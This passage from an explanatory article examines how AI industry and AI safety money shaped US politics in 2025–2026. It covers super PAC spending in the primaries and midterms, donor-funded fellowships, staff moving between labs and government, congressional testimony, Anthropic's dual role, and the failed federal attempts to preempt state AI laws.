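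But the campaign may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future wanted to show legislators that it would attack them if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement, and that Public First wanted to show them that it would defend them. Bores had warned during the campaign that the attacks would deter others.

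The deterrent did not work in Illinois. Two weeks after Bores lost, the state's governor signed a stricter AI law than New York's. The best evidence that Leading the Future's spending worked would be legislators who quietly decided not to propose a bill, but they are harder to find and have little reason to identify themselves.

### The November midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the whole election cycle, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Press reports also give a figure of $250 million, but most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry.

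Both AI networks became more cautious after New York. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. It had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules, which are meant to show who received a committee's money.

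Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other competitive race. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

The safety side also had mixed results in the close races listed in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat, and had supported a Nebraska senator who kept his. It also spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican win a primary, but he then lost to the Democrat.

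Super PACs can make their results look better by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for the main crypto network, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also preferred safe seats, so its overall win rate would be just as uninformative.

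Democrats did well nearly everywhere in November, so it is hard to say what either AI network changed. Safety advocates also can't easily claim the election as a vote for their own proposals. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the backlash to data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a survey of more than 6,000 people cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

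### Fellowships and grants

Safety-minded donors have put much of their money into research and people. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that advises policymakers on AI.

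It also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico reported in October 2023 that this money had paid for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Congressional offices are short of staff who understand machine learning, so they readily welcome an expert they don't have to pay. A fellow can draft questions for a hearing, explain a technical report or warn that a clause won't work, and none of this will appear in lobbying disclosures.

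In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The donors to both programmes had an interest in what Congress decided, though they did not choose the fellows' daily work.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, is the clearest case of a grant recipient changing a federal rule. It received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and, according to Politico, helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn. The order made companies report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later used too. It was in force for about 15 months, until President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

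### Moving between labs and government

The Biden administration hired from the safety community, and several of its officials later went to Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the safety framework, became head of AI safety at the government's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. In Britain, former prime minister Rishi Sunak has taken advisory jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft.

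These moves can help a company because a former official knows who makes a decision and what would persuade them. Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to work for, though nobody has shown that this happened at the institute.

Under Trump, people from venture capital and the rest of the technology industry have had better access. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were both venture capitalists. Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, as did Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and is now a vice chair of Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it will assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

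Issue One also points to the White House's AI advisory council, which includes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen. Andreessen also helps to fund Leading the Future, and a former colleague of his helps to run the White House's AI task force. No safety group has a comparable combination of funding and White House access.

Access to the White House did not spare OpenAI and Anthropic from federal scrutiny. In October, the month after their leaders attended the White House lunch, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed both companies for documents about recent AI security incidents.

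### Who testifies

Congress has been more open to safety researchers than Trump's White House has, but how open depends on who chairs the committee. In May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Altman, the AI critic Gary Marcus and an IBM executive. That July it heard from Amodei, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics who worry about catastrophic risk. In September 2024 it heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

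In May 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, heard from Altman, Microsoft's president, and the chief executives of a chipmaker and a cloud computing company. Altman, who had suggested a licensing agency to senators in 2023, told the committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous.

The chair and the party leaders on a committee choose its witnesses, often to support a case they already want to make. A researcher's testimony can give a sympathetic senator better arguments, but it may not persuade the others. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, but Congress never passed the proposal.

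### Is the safety movement too influential?

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that a small, wealthy movement has had far more influence than its size or evidence justifies. They say a few billionaires funded fellowships, think tanks and advocacy groups that all warned of similar dangers, which made a minority view look like a consensus. Many of those involved belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often ranks AI among the greatest threats to humanity. Some critics also think the movement drew attention away from the harms AI already causes.

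The movement certainly has money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. That is several times what the six companies in the table above spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025 combined. The institute could not spend it all on politics, but a comparison based only on lobbying disclosures would leave it out.

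Safety advocates reply that the companies can easily spend more when they need to, and that Horizon does not tell its fellows which policies to support. They also argue that donors paid for this work because nobody else would. In 2019 few people in government were thinking about dangerous abilities in AI models, so the experts officials later needed were mostly people the donors had supported. The Hugging Face incident has since made the warnings less speculative.

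The critics have a good case about 2023, when the movement had unusual access and most of the dangers it described were still forecasts. Their case is weaker for later years, because the movement's access in Washington shrank when the administration changed, and its most ambitious requests, such as licensing, did not become law.

### Which side is Anthropic on?

If we count Anthropic as a safety advocate, the safety side has considerable financial power. It outspent Leading the Future in the primaries and has a larger lobbying operation than OpenAI. If we count Anthropic as part of the industry, two companies and their backers were fighting over how to regulate AI, and independent safety groups had much less money than either company and its backers.

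Anthropic's money has supported candidates who want rules that would bind Anthropic too, but the company also has interests of its own, so neither description is quite right. Public First might hesitate to attack a bill that Anthropic had drafted. Earle reports that some members of Congress already suspect the company of using safety to hold back its competitors.

Individual donors are also part of the connection. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and so did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped start the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, the movement's future budget will depend on the price of Anthropic's shares.

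So far this hasn't kept advocates quiet. Encode attacked Anthropic's leaked bill, and the Center for AI Safety campaigned against the company the day before its shares went on sale. Both groups would be more persuasive as independent critics if every safety group disclosed its donors and how much of its money came from people with a stake in a lab.

### What the money bought on preemption

Preemption is a good test of how effective the industry's spending is, because Leading the Future and several of the largest companies wanted it and most of the safety movement opposed it.

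| Attempt | What it would have done to state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | The House passed it, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Defence bill, November and December 2025 | Replaced them with a federal standard, on terms that leaders never settled | Republican leaders left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenged them in court and withheld some broadband money | Trump signed it, but states kept passing laws |
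| House draft, June 2026 | Stopped states from regulating the development of models for three years, in return for federal duties | A version became the FRONTIER Act, which has had no floor vote |

In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year ban. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $53 million on federal lobbying that year, though only part of it was for AI. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, but Anthropic lobbied on a much smaller scale at the time.

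The Senate vote shows that money was not enough to save the ban, though safety groups probably played only a small part in defeating it. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote against the ban. Children's safety groups also opposed it, as did musicians who wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI copies of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly agreed to a five-year version with Cruz, then withdrew and led the effort to remove the ban. Republican senators probably feared other members of this coalition more than they feared safety advocates.

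Leading the Future was founded the month after preemption's first defeat, so that defeat is not evidence of how much influence super PACs have. In November, its advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a national standard, and preemption failed again within weeks. The campaign may have had too little time to work, but the prospect of $100 million in election spending did not persuade enough members of Congress either.

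The companies had more success with the president, who didn't need votes in Congress to sign an executive order. The order fits what Sacks and Andreessen wanted, and they had the access to ask for it. But Trump also wanted it himself, and an executive order can't repeal a state law.

The industry's spending may have done more to prevent federal regulation than to win preemption of state laws. Most bills fail, so blocking one is easier than getting one passed. In 2026 Congress passed neither federal rules for the labs nor a preemption law, which left the states free to act. The result might have been the same without any lobbying, so it is hard to credit the industry with the absence of a federal law.

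The terms on which Congress might accept preemption have become worse for the industry. In 2025 House Republicans offered nothing in exchange for it. The 2026 draft included federal duties for developers, and by December its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, and Anthropic both wanted the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. In January, Leading the Future will have to make its case to a Democratic Congress that includes Annie Andrews in the Senate, and it will have a fifth of the money it started with.
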